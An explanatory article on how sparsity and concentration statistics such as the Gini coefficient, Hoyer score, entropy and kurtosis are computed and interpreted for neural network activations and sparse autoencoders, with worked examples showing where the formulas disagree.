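# What sparsity and concentration statistics reveal about neural network internals

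## What is being measured, and what would count as meaning

Sparsity and concentration statistics measure, in a single number, how unevenly a quantity is spread across the parts of a neural network. One of the best known is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 when every part has the same amount and approaches 1 when one part has all of it.

A high Gini coefficient for the outputs of a language model's layer does not show that the layer is interpretable. A layer of 1,000 neurons has a coefficient of 0.9 if 100 neurons are active at equal strength and the other 900 are silent. If the 100 active neurons were chosen at random for each input, the coefficient would still be 0.9, even though no neuron's activity would be related to any property of the text.

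Some papers treat concentration statistics as measures of interpretability. *Prototype Transformer* (2026), which proposes a language model architecture meant to be interpretable by design, lists the Gini coefficient and entropy of the model's activations among "additional interpretability metrics". *Multi-Scale Harmonic Encoding for Feature-Wise Graph Message Passing* (2025), which is about networks that process graphs, uses the same two statistics as "standard metrics" of interpretability. Whether they measure interpretability depends on whether they predict some sign of structure other than sparsity itself, such as a causal effect on the output or a difference between a trained network and a random one.

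### Neurons, features and superposition

A neural network processes an input through layers of neurons, and each neuron outputs a number called its activation. A language model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a new set of activations for every token. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, also carry a running sum from layer to layer, called the residual stream. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that whatever one sublayer adds to this stream stays there until a later sublayer cancels it. The activations at any one place in the network form a list of numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

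Some neurons are monosemantic, meaning they respond to a single concept. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) mentions the curve detectors in the early layers of an image classifier. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. A neuron that responds to several concepts is polysemantic. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a single neuron that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

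So researchers mostly look for concepts in directions in activation space instead. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this is French", and it corresponds to one of these directions. The activation vector is then roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". That each feature corresponds to a single direction is still an assumption. Days of the week, for instance, appear to lie on a circle in a two-dimensional plane, though Shi and colleagues describe the interpretation of that finding as contested.

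A space of *n* dimensions has at most *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. In superposition, a network stores more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This overlap causes interference, which means that a readout of one feature also includes a little of every other active feature that overlaps with it.

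Sparsity keeps that price down, and the smallest possible case shows how. Shi and colleagues take two features and one dimension. Each feature is on (1) with probability *p* and otherwise off (0), independently of the other, and the network stores only the difference, $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive *h* means that the first feature is on and a negative *h* means the second, so a ReLU (a function that turns negative numbers into zero) can read off either one exactly. The scheme fails only when both features are on, because they cancel, and this happens with probability $p^2$. The share of each feature's variance that the readout recovers is $1 - p/(1-p)$. That is about 0.99 for a feature present on one input in a hundred, 0.89 for one in ten, and nothing at all for one in two. (A purely linear readout gets exactly half, whatever *p* is.)

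Training can produce such arrangements without anyone designing them. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it represented four, arranged in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five as a pentagon.

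Superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable, but they can also arise without it, which makes a Gini coefficient computed over neurons harder to interpret. If two features each align with one of two neurons, rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features. Shi and colleagues do not count this as superposition, because the two directions are still at right angles and reversing the rotation recovers the original arrangement. Before the rotation, an input with one active feature activates only one neuron. Afterwards, it activates both equally. The Gini coefficient therefore falls from the highest value possible for two entries to zero, even though the network represents exactly what it did before.

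The same is true of larger layers. A rare, perfectly clean feature whose direction is spread across a thousand neurons activates all of them together, so a layer can have very sparse features and a low Gini. In some layers, an activation function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons special axes. In other layers, Elhage and colleagues argue, it makes no sense to ask whether a neuron is interpretable.

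### Sparse autoencoders and attributions

If features are directions and nobody knows which directions, something has to find them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the recorded activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a much longer list *z*, whose entries go by the name of latents. Its decoder then rebuilds *x* as a weighted sum of learned directions, one for each latent, and these directions make up the dictionary. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic form:

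$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D z + b_D$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The columns of $W_D$ are the dictionary. Training minimizes the loss $\mathcal{L}$. Its first term is the reconstruction error, and its second is the L1 norm of the latents, the sum of their absolute values. λ sets how much error to accept for a given reduction in activity. L1 is a stand-in for L0, the number of nonzero latents, which is what researchers actually want to keep small. A common variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest latents on each token. Shu and colleagues point out that without any sparsity constraint, a wide dictionary could reconstruct its input without disentangling anything.

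*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) mostly used TopK SAEs that had 64 times as many latents as the activations had dimensions and kept 32 latents per token. An L0 of 32 in such an SAE is a setting, so it would be the same whatever the network had learned.

Concentration statistics are also often computed on attributions, which are scores for how much each input or component contributed to an output. There may be a score for every pixel in an image or, in *Multi-Scale Harmonic Encoding for Feature-Wise Graph Message Passing*, for every node in a graph. A high Gini for the graph means that a few nodes hold most of the total score, but it doesn't show that the network relied on those nodes.

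### Why researchers expected sparse to mean interpretable

The expectation is older than language models. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, wanted to explain why certain cells in the mammalian visual cortex respond to small, oriented, edge-like patterns. They conjectured that natural images have "sparse structure", meaning that a few descriptors from a large set are enough to describe any one image. They modelled an image patch as a weighted sum of basis functions and trained these to minimise a loss with two terms, one penalising reconstruction error and the other penalising activity spread over many coefficients. One penalty they tried was the absolute value of each coefficient, which makes that version essentially the SAE loss above. The main difference is that they solved for each image's coefficients iteratively,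 whereas an SAE computes them in one pass.

Besides keeping most coefficients small, the sparsity penalty helps determine which axes the model learns. Reconstruction error alone cannot single out a set of axes, because rotating the basis functions and the coefficients together gives the same image. For two coefficient vectors of equal length, the penalty is smaller for the one that lies along an axis than for the one that points between axes, so training favours axes that tend to be active one at a time.

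On artificial images that Olshausen and Field had assembled from known sparse parts, the learned functions matched the parts, even when these overlapped. On patches of nature photographs, nearly all of the 192 learned functions were localised, and they were oriented and tuned to different scales, much like the receptive fields that physiologists had measured. Principal components, the standard alternative, were not localised and mostly looked nothing like receptive fields. Olshausen and Field also reported that the coefficients had become sparser, but the persuasive evidence was the recovery of known parts and the resemblance to real cells, neither of which is a sparsity statistic. Their follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), focused on codes with more elements than the input has dimensions, as in an SAE's dictionary.

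Interpretability researchers reached SAEs by way of superposition. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, describe the route as a hypothesis about features, a confirmation in a toy setting, and then a practical tool at scale. The hypothesis has two parts that are easy to run together:

- *Features are sparse.* Any one concept is absent from most inputs, and any one input contains few of the concepts that the network can represent.
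- *Sparse units are features.* A neuron or latent that is rarely active stands for one concept.

Everyday examples support the claim that features are sparse in language and images. Most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King, to borrow an example from Elhage and colleagues, and most positions in an image do not contain a dog's head. But Heap and colleagues observe that a useful concept in a board game, such as a knight fork in chess, may not be sparse. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, also suggests that frequent features may need cleaner directions than superposition gives them.

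If features are sparse, a unit that tracks one will be sparse too, so a sparse unit is some evidence of a feature. The strength of that evidence depends on how many other kinds of unit could also be sparse, and many could. Karvonen and colleagues describe the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1, which could reconstruct every activation vector perfectly by giving each its own latent, without explaining anything about them.

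They also describe a more ordinary problem, feature absorption. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for "mammal" and another for "pig", so text about pigs activates both. If the "mammal" latent comes to mean "mammal, except pigs" and the "pig" latent takes over the missing part, text about pigs needs only one latent. This improves L0 but makes the dictionary worse. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) see the general difficulty as a lack of uniqueness. A trained SAE is evidence that one sparse basis reconstructs the activations well, but other bases may do so too.

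So the inference from "sparse" to "feature" is reasonable as a guess and invalid as a deduction. It needs checking against something else.

### Independent standards

The most direct check is whether an SAE recovers known features. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers build artificial activations from directions they choose themselves. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, pairs each latent with at most one true feature, and averages the cosine similarity of the pairs (1 is a perfect match). It also tests whether a latent fires when its feature does. This task is easier than working with a real network because every feature is a direction by construction. An SAE's failure here is therefore strong evidence against it, but success is little evidence that it would work on a language model.

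An SAE can reconstruct much of its input while recovering few of the underlying directions. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues with 3,200 known directions and SAEs of 3,200 latents at matched sparsity. Two popular designs explained about two thirds of the variance but came close to only 3 of the 3,200 directions. In the same setting, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them.

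Real language models have no answer key, so researchers often use the AutoInterp score instead. A language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a description of the latent. A judge, also a language model, then uses the description to predict which new passages will activate the latent, and the score is the judge's accuracy. Joshi and colleagues stress that a high score does not show whether the latent does anything in the network.

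Sparse probing starts with a concept and a set of texts labelled for it, such as positive or negative sentiment. The researcher picks the *k* latents whose average activity differs most between the two groups and trains a simple classifier on those alone. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), high accuracy at small *k* means that the concept aligns with a few latents. The test covers only concepts that somebody has labelled, but it is repeatable. In an audit that Shi and colleagues summarise, probing scores for a fixed dictionary varied by as little as 0.2 per cent between random seeds, while another benchmark score varied by as much as 23 per cent.

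None of these three alters the network, but causal ablation does. The researcher sets a unit to zero, or to its average, and measures how the output changes. A unit can detect a concept without mattering much to the output. Shi and colleagues cite work by Gurnee and colleagues on neurons that detect French text. Removing one such neuron raised the loss (the model's prediction error) by 8 per cent in a model of 70 million parameters, but by 0.2 per cent in one of 6.9 billion. Such a result also holds only for the kind of ablation and the prompts the researcher tried.

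The last check is to compare the system with a null model, a version of it that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues replaced a transformer's weights with random noise of the same mean and variance, and found that in many settings common SAE scores barely changed. Unlike the other checks, this one applies directly to the sparsity statistic. Olshausen and Field had earlier made a similar comparison using kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails of a distribution are. The kurtosis of their coefficients was 20 after training and 7.0 with random basis functions. Even 7.0 is above the value for a Gaussian, because the penalty makes activity sparser whatever the basis, so only the rise from 7.0 to 20 is due to learning. For the layer with a Gini of 0.9, the corresponding baseline is the Gini of the same layer with random weights.

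## Choosing a formula

The Gini coefficient is one of more than a dozen formulas that researchers use to measure sparsity. Nearly all of them rate a list of equal numbers as the least sparse and a list with a single non-zero number as the most sparse. They can rank lists between those extremes differently, so a finding that one layer is sparser than another may depend on the formula.

Consider two layers of eight neurons each. On the same input, their activations are

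$$A = (4, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), \qquad B = (8, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1)$$

Layer A has fewer active neurons, but layer B has one neuron that is far ahead of the rest.

### The formulas

We write $x_1, \dots, x_N$ for the absolute values of the entries. The simplest statistic is L0, the number of non-zero entries, which is 2 for A and 8 for B. But L0 counts an entry of 0.000001 as much as an entry of 8. Activations in a language model are rarely exactly zero, as *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) points out, so a layer's L0 is usually just its width.

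A common repair is to count only the entries above a threshold ε:

$$L_0^{\epsilon} = \#\{i : x_i > \epsilon\}$$

The count then depends on the threshold ε. For B, it is 8 when ε is 0.9 and 1 when ε is 1.1. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) instead counts how many of the largest latents make up 75 or 95 per cent of the total activation on an input. A takes two entries to reach either percentage, while B takes five to reach 75 per cent and all eight to reach 95.

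L1 is the sum of the entries, 8 for A and 15 for B. It changes with the overall scale, so doubling A would give it an L1 of 16 and put it above B. This causes trouble in SAE training, where, as Shi and colleagues note, the L1 penalty favours smaller latents even if exactly the same ones fire. Dividing by L2 removes the scale:

$$\frac{L_1}{L_2} = \frac{\sum_i x_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2}}$$

This ratio runs from 1, for a single non-zero entry, to $\sqrt{N}$, for equal entries. Hoyer, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, turned it round and rescaled it to run from 0 (equal) to 1 (one non-zero entry):

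$$\mathrm{Hoyer} = \frac{\sqrt{N} - L_1/L_2}{\sqrt{N} - 1}$$

The Gini coefficient comes from a graph. Sort the entries from smallest to largest and plot the share of the total held by the smallest tenth of them, the smallest two tenths, and so on. Equal entries give a straight diagonal, and unequal entries give a curve that sags below it. The coefficient is twice the area between the two. Goswami, Murthy and Das (2016), in *Sparsity Measure of a Network Graph*, cut the area under the curve into a triangle and a row of trapeziums, which leads to the usual formula:

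$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{x_{(i)}}{L_1}\left(\frac{N - i + \frac{1}{2}}{N}\right), \qquad x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(N)}$$

The formulas in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* and *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025) look different from this one and from each other, but all three give the same number. *On the bias of the Gini estimator* (2025) uses a definition that doesn't require sorting, which is the average difference between two entries drawn at random, divided by twice the mean.

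Entropy starts by turning the entries into shares of the total, $p_i = x_i / L_1$. The Shannon entropy and the effective number are then

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad N_{\mathrm{eff}} = e^{H}$$

The effective number is easier to read than the entropy, because *k* equal entries and any number of zeros give exactly *k*. The participation ratio has the same property:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i x_i\right)^2}{\sum_i x_i^2} = \left(\frac{L_1}{L_2}\right)^2$$

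Researchers often apply the participation ratio to the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix, which measure how much the activations vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes the ratio as a "softer" version of rank, which is the number of non-zero eigenvalues. If *n* eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is *n*. If one of the *n* shrinks a little, the ratio falls to between *n* − 1 and *n*, but the rank stays at *n* until that eigenvalue reaches zero.

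These counts belong to one family. Lopes (2015), in *Compressed Sensing without Sparsity Assumptions*, defined

$$s_q = \left(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

which gives L0 as *q* approaches 0, the effective number as *q* approaches 1, and the participation ratio at *q* = 2. As *q* goes to infinity, it becomes the total divided by the largest entry. A larger *q* gives less weight to small entries. For A the answer is 2 whatever *q* is, because its active entries are equal. For B it falls from 8 to 4.95, then to 3.17, and finally to 1.88. The gap between the effective number and the participation ratio is therefore informative in itself. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) warns that the two can diverge when the eigenvalues have a heavy tail, since entropy is more sensitive to the tail.

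Kurtosis uses fourth powers. The ordinary version subtracts the mean $\bar{x}$ first:

$$\mathrm{kurtosis} = \frac{N \sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^4}{\left(\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2\right)^2}$$

Here the $x_i$ keep their signs. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, use the name for something slightly different, which neither subtracts the mean nor includes the factor *N*:

$$\kappa_4 = \frac{\sum_i x_i^4}{\left(\sum_i x_i^2\right)^2}$$

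If the entries have a mean of zero, ordinary kurtosis is *N* times this fourth-moment ratio. A Gaussian's value of 3 applies only to ordinary kurtosis. Physicists call the fourth-moment ratio the inverse participation ratio. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) uses it to tell whether an eigenvector is localised on a few sites. The ratio is about 1/*N* if the vector is spread evenly over all *N* sites, but it stays well above zero as *N* grows if a few sites hold most of the weight.

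### Why the rankings disagree

| Statistic | A | B | Sparser |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 2 | 8 | A |
| L1 | 8 | 15 | A, at this scale |
| L1/L2 | 1.41 | 1.78 | A |
| Hoyer | 0.77 | 0.57 | A |
| Gini | 0.75 | 0.41 | A |
| Effective number | 2 | 4.95 | A |
| Participation ratio | 2 | 3.17 | A |
| Fourth-moment ratio | 0.50 | 0.81 | B |
| Ordinary kurtosis | 2.33 | 6.14 | B |

The two statistics based on fourth powers rank B as sparser because fourth powers make its seven small entries negligible. Those entries hold 47 per cent of the total activation but contribute only 7 to the sum of fourth powers, while the large entry contributes 4,096. The ratio is almost exactly the square of the largest entry's share of the sum of squares, (64/71)² or 0.81. The seven small activations would have to double, from 1 to 2, before the ratio for B fell below A's 0.50.

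For the same reason, the fourth-moment ratio rises little until a list is very sparse. Hurley and Rickard saw this when they measured random lists of zeros and ones. With *k* ones, the ratio is 1/*k*. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, going from 1,000 active neurons to 100 raises it from 0.001 to 0.01, while going from 10 to 1 raises it from 0.1 to 1. They considered this a concern for anyone optimising sparsity, because the ratio hardly changes over most of the range.

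Squaring the entries first reverses the ranking by L1/L2, Hoyer, Gini, the effective number and the participation ratio, but not by L0 or L1. The fourth-moment ratio is the reciprocal of the participation ratio of the *squared* entries. If the entropy also uses shares of the squares, $p_i = x_i^2 / \sum_j x_j^2$, the effective number for B falls from 4.95 to 1.67 while A's stays at 2, so B becomes the sparser layer by entropy as well. Lopes takes shares of the magnitudes, while Hurley and Rickard and *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* take shares of the squares. If a paper reports "the entropy of the activations" without specifying which shares it uses, it omits a choice that can change the conclusion.

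Subtracting the mean causes a separate problem, which is that a high kurtosis on non-negative activations does not mean that most neurons are close to silent. Ordinary kurtosis is 6.14 for B, and it would still be 6.14 if the seven weaker neurons had activations of 7 instead of 1, because any list with one high value and seven equal lower ones gives the same result.

Both rankings of A and B are correct. B is more concentrated if concentration means how far a single neuron dominates, and A is more concentrated if it means how few neurons account for the layer's activity.

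### Six criteria

Hurley and Rickard tried to choose among the formulas by listing six criteria that a good measure of sparsity should meet. Four come from the economist Hugh Dalton's 1920 work on inequality, which is why the criteria have names about money.

- *Robin Hood.* Moving some of a larger entry to a smaller one lowers sparsity, provided the amount is less than half the gap between them.
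- *Scaling.* Multiplying every entry by the same positive number changes nothing.
- *Rising Tide.* Adding the same positive amount to every entry lowers sparsity, unless the entries were all equal to begin with.
- *Cloning.* Joining a list to an exact copy of itself changes nothing.
- *Bill Gates.* Once an entry is large enough, making it larger still raises sparsity.
- *Babies.* Adding an entry of zero raises sparsity.

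They checked fifteen measures against these six criteria, proving each pass and giving a counterexample for most failures. Only the Gini coefficient met all six. Hoyer came second, failing only Cloning, a requirement they admitted was "arguable" for some applications. Appending a copy of A to itself lowers Hoyer from 0.77 to 0.67 but leaves Gini at 0.75.

The fourth-moment ratio failed the Robin Hood, Cloning and Babies tests. The last two failures disappear when the missing factor *N* is restored. The Robin Hood failure is more serious. Moving 0.01 from the middle entry of (0.3, 1, 2) to the smallest makes the list more equal, so the ratio should fall, but it rises from 0.656 to 0.659. The transfer reduces the sum of squares in the denominator but barely changes the numerator, because most of the numerator comes from the fourth power of 2.

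The six criteria overlap, so meeting all of them is easier than it sounds. Hurley and Rickard prove that any measure that satisfies Robin Hood and Scaling also satisfies Bill Gates, and that if it satisfies Cloning as well, it also satisfies Babies. Robin Hood and Scaling also imply Rising Tide, because adding a constant to every entry and then scaling the list back to its old total moves each entry the same fraction of the way towards the mean, which a series of Robin Hood transfers could also do. So only Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning are independent requirements.

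(The overlap also exposes a slip in the preprint, whose table has L2/L1 passing Robin Hood and Scaling but failing Rising Tide. For lists of one length, Hoyer is only a rescaled version of the same ratio, and the table has Hoyer passing. On the preprint's own test case, where (1, 3, 5) becomes (1.5, 3.5, 5.5), L2/L1 falls from 0.657 to 0.637, as it should.)

Nor is Gini the only measure that qualifies, although papers still cite the preprint for that claim. The abstract of the journal version, *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2009), names two: Gini and a measure called the *pq*-mean. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective*, proved that a closely related measure, the PQ Index, meets all six as well. In its simplest form it is

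$$I_{1,2} = 1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\cdot\frac{L_1}{L_2}$$

Hoyer is this same quantity divided by $1 - 1/\sqrt{N}$, so that a list with a single non-zero entry always scores exactly 1. This divisor depends on the length of the list, which is the only reason Hoyer fails Cloning. The PQ Index of A is 0.50 both before and after copying.

In *A Generalised Differential Framework for Measuring Signal Sparsity*, Maronidis, Chatzilari and colleagues (2016) built a family of measures that meet the criteria, with Gini as its first member. When they used these measures to reconstruct compressed signals, the best one depended on the type of data, how sparse it was and how heavily they had compressed it. This is some evidence against looking for a single best formula.

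The criteria do not settle the ranking of A and B either. The largest entry holds 50 per cent of the total in A and 53 per cent in B, but the largest two hold 100 per cent in A and only 60 per cent in B. Because the lead changes, no series of Robin Hood transfers, with or without rescaling, can turn one list into the other. Lopes relies on the general principle, which mathematicians call majorisation. If one list's largest entries hold at least as big a share as the other's at every count (the top one, the top two, and so on), that list is at least as sparse under every member of the family $s_q$, and also under Gini and Hoyer when the lists are equally long. If each list has the larger share at some count, as with A and B, reasonable formulas can rank the lists differently. Within Lopes's own family, A is sparser at *q* = 2, but B is sparser once *q* reaches about 11.

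Comparing these running shares is therefore a quick check before choosing a statistic. If they do not cross, all formulas that satisfy Robin Hood and Scaling will give the same ranking. The check has to use the same entries as the formula, because squaring them first can create or remove a crossing.

### Zeros and the width of a dictionary

Each criterion is a decision about what counts as sparser, and the decisions that suit incomes do not always suit neural networks. Under Scaling, only relative size matters. Maronidis and colleagues accept that five entries of $10^{-10}$ each are therefore not sparse at all. This is sensible for a signal whose units are arbitrary, but it gives a layer whose neurons are all almost silent the same score as one whose neurons all fire strongly. A layer of exact zeros gets no score, because the formulas divide by zero. Diao and colleagues remark that a list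 of zeros is sparse if one counts important entries but dense if one looks at how evenly the energy is spread.

The Babies criterion matters more in practice. Appending eight zeros to A raises its Gini from 0.75 to 0.875, although the two active neurons are unchanged. L0, the effective number and the participation ratio all stay at 2. In a population, adding a newborn with no money arguably increases inequality. In a sparse autoencoder, the researcher chooses the number of latents, and adding a thousand silent ones need not change how the network represents the input. An attribution map has the same problem if a larger image adds blank background. The problem does not arise when every list has the same length. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which measures small changes to images that fool a classifier, chose Gini and Hoyer on the grounds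 that they have the most important properties for inputs of fixed size.

The effect of zeros on the Gini coefficient has an exact formula. Suppose that *k* of the *N* entries are non-zero, and that these have a mean of *m* and a Gini of *G'* among themselves. Draw two entries at random, allowing the same one twice, and find the average difference between them:

- Both are non-zero with probability $(k/N)^2$. By the definition of *G'*, their average difference is $2mG'$.
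- Exactly one is zero with probability $2(k/N)(1 - k/N)$. The difference is then the other entry, which averages *m*.
- Otherwise both are zero and the difference is zero.

The mean of the whole list is $(k/N)m$. Dividing the average difference by twice this mean gives

$$G = \frac{(k/N)^2 \cdot 2mG' + 2(k/N)(1 - k/N)\,m}{2(k/N)\,m} = 1 - \frac{k}{N} + \frac{k}{N}\,G'$$

For A, *k*/*N* is 2/8 and *G'* is 0, so *G* is 0.75. With the extra zeros, *k*/*N* is 2/16 and *G* is 0.875. *Semiparametric inference on Gini indices of two semicontinuous populations* (Yuan, Li and Wu, 2021) uses an equivalent expression for data such as hospital charges, where many patients have no costs.

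In SAEs, *k*/*N* is tiny, so the minimum Gini is close to 1. In a dictionary of 32,768 latents, a token that activates 200 of them has a Gini of at least 0.9939. For a token that activates only 20, the minimum is 0.9994, about half a percentage point higher. In a TopK SAE, the researcher's choice of *k* and *N* fixes nearly all of the Gini before training begins.

More decimal places do not solve the problem, as rearranging the formula shows:

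$$1 - G = \frac{k}{N}\,(1 - G')$$

The Gini coefficient depends on both the number of active latents and the inequality among them, and the two can offset each other. A token with 20 equally strong active latents has a Gini of 0.9994, and so does a token with 200 active latents, a few of them dominant, whose Gini among themselves is 0.9. Reporting *G* to more decimal places would not distinguish the two tokens, because their values are equal.

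It is better to compute the Gini coefficient on the non-zero entries alone (*G'*) and to report L0 beside it. L0 then gives the number of active latents, and *G'* measures how unevenly activation is spread among them. Readers can recover the usual coefficient from these two numbers and *N*. When comparing tokens with very few active latents, the limit on *G'* matters. With *k* active latents it cannot exceed $1 - 1/k$, which is 0.5 for two latents and 0.95 for twenty.

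L0 must accompany *G'* because dropping the zeros discards information. Goswami and colleagues met a related problem in networks of people or web pages. In a ring of 1,000 nodes, each linked only to its two neighbours, every node has the same number of links, so the Gini of those numbers is 0, even though the ring has only 1,000 of the 499,500 possible links. Their index is a weighted average of the Gini and 1, with the weight on 1 equal to the proportion of missing links, just as the formula above combines *G'* with 1. It gives the ring a score of 0.998.

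If the entries are never exactly zero, choosing which to keep requires another rule. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) scores how strongly a latent promotes each token in the vocabulary and computes the Gini on only the top *k* scores. It also computes entropy at several cut-offs, from the top 10 tokens to the full vocabulary, so readers can see whether a conclusion depends on the cut-off. For entropy, it converts scores to shares with a softmax, which exponentiates them before dividing by the total. Doubling every score therefore makes the distribution more concentrated, so this version of entropy does not satisfy Scaling.

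The identity also helps interpret published results. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares how evenly two kinds of SAE use their dictionaries, at an L0 of about 128. The Gini was 0.903 for a TopK SAE and 0.670 for the paper's own design. About 3 per cent of the latents in the paper's design were dead, meaning they never fired. If the Gini of 0.670 includes these latents as zeros, removing them lowers it only to about 0.66, so almost all of the inequality is among latents that fire.

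## Choosing which numbers go into the formula

The activations of a layer form a table with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. Applying a sparsity formula to a row measures population sparsity, which is high if few neurons respond to that input. Applying it to a column measures lifetime sparsity, which is high if the neuron responds to few inputs. In an SAE, L0 is a population measure, and how often a latent fires is a lifetime measure. A TopK SAE fixes L0 but lets firing frequency vary from latent to latent.

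### Rows and columns

Here are two tables for four inputs and four neurons:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&0\\ 0&0&0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\ 1&0&0&0\\ 1&0&0&0\\ 1&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

In C, each neuron responds to a different input. In D, the first neuron responds to every input and the other three are dead. The activations therefore identify the input in C but are the same for every input in D.

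| Gini coefficient of | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| each input (row) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| all 16 entries pooled | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| each neuron (column) | 0.75 | 0 for the live neuron, undefined for the dead ones |

Tables C and D differ only in which columns contain the 1s. Every row in both tables has one 1 and three 0s. The formulas in the previous section don't depend on the order of the entries, so each formula gives the same value for every row of C and D. Pooling the entries doesn't distinguish the tables either, because both contain four 1s and twelve 0s.

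Even column scores can mislead if dead neurons get a score. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) gives a list of zeros a Hoyer score of 1, the maximum. If we apply the same rule to Gini, the average over D's neurons is (0 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75, the same as for C.

Leon's own results show how much dead neurons can affect the average. He trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on a puzzle in which three of 40 input signs determine the answer, using many combinations of mechanisms borrowed from biology. The average Hoyer score per neuron was 0.857 in the fifteen best combinations and 0.498 in the fifteen worst, but about 71 per cent of the neurons were dead in the best group and almost none in the worst. If dead neurons score 1, the live ones in the best group average (0.857 − 0.713)/0.287, or about 0.50, so they were no more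 selective than the neurons in the worst group.

The combination that solved the puzzle soonest comes close to D. Its neurons were silent on 86.3 per cent of inputs on average, but 83.3 per cent of them were dead, so the live ones were silent on only about 18 per cent. Leon reads the dead neurons as a sign of a compact solution, and his separate finding that about seven neurons were enough to reproduce the network's decisions supports this. The network had learned to use few neurons, which is different from having selective ones.

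### The distinction in neuroscience

Neuroscientists needed both measures because they could often record only one neuron at a time, which gave them columns when they wanted to know about rows. Rolls and Treves (2011), in *The neuronal encoding of information in the brain*, use one formula for both:

$$a = \frac{\left(\sum_i r_i / n\right)^2}{\sum_i r_i^2 / n}$$

For lifetime sparsity, $r_i$ is one neuron's firing rate for the *i*th of *n* stimuli. For population sparsity, it is the rate of the *i*th of *n* neurons for one stimulus. The result is the participation ratio divided by *n*, so a *low* value means sparse. Vinje and Gallant turned it round and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1:

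$$S = \frac{1 - a}{1 - 1/n}$$

*Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* applies this version in both directions. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* also credits its formula to Vinje and Gallant but leaves out the denominator. For any row of C, the formula gives 1 with the denominator and 0.75 without it.

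In 2001 Willmore and Tolhurst compared several codes for natural images and found that lifetime kurtosis was uncorrelated with population sparsity. Filters resembling the cells of the visual cortex, which many people had assumed to be sparse in both senses, had rather low population sparsity. Principal components had the highest, probably because a few of them account for most of the variation in natural images, so the same few are strongly active for most images, much as in D. But principal components had failed an independent check, since most of them looked nothing like receptive fields in Olshausen and Field's work.

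The two measures sometimes agree. Rolls and Treves report an average of 0.77 for both in 29 neurons from macaque visual cortex, tested with 20 images. They attribute this to the neurons' independent tuning; the average correlation between pairs was only 0.05. But independence is not enough. The neurons in D never vary, so no two vary together, yet the two measures disagree completely. For the measures to agree, the neurons also need similar average rates, which the experimenters ensured by rescaling every neuron to the same mean before computing population sparsity.

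*Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer*, which also recorded from macaques, measured population sparsity directly in a large group of neurons. Population sparsity was comparable to lifetime sparsity, but the activity was considerably sparser than earlier estimates from single neurons. A given image drove only about 0.5 per cent of the neurons to at least half of their maximum response.

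We also have to choose what counts as one column. Adding C's neurons together in pairs lowers the Gini of each row from 0.75 to 0.5. In *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013) wanted to compare a simulation with ferret recordings in which each electrode picked up several neurons. They therefore summed random groups of eight simulated neurons, which made the changes in sparsity larger than they were for single neurons.

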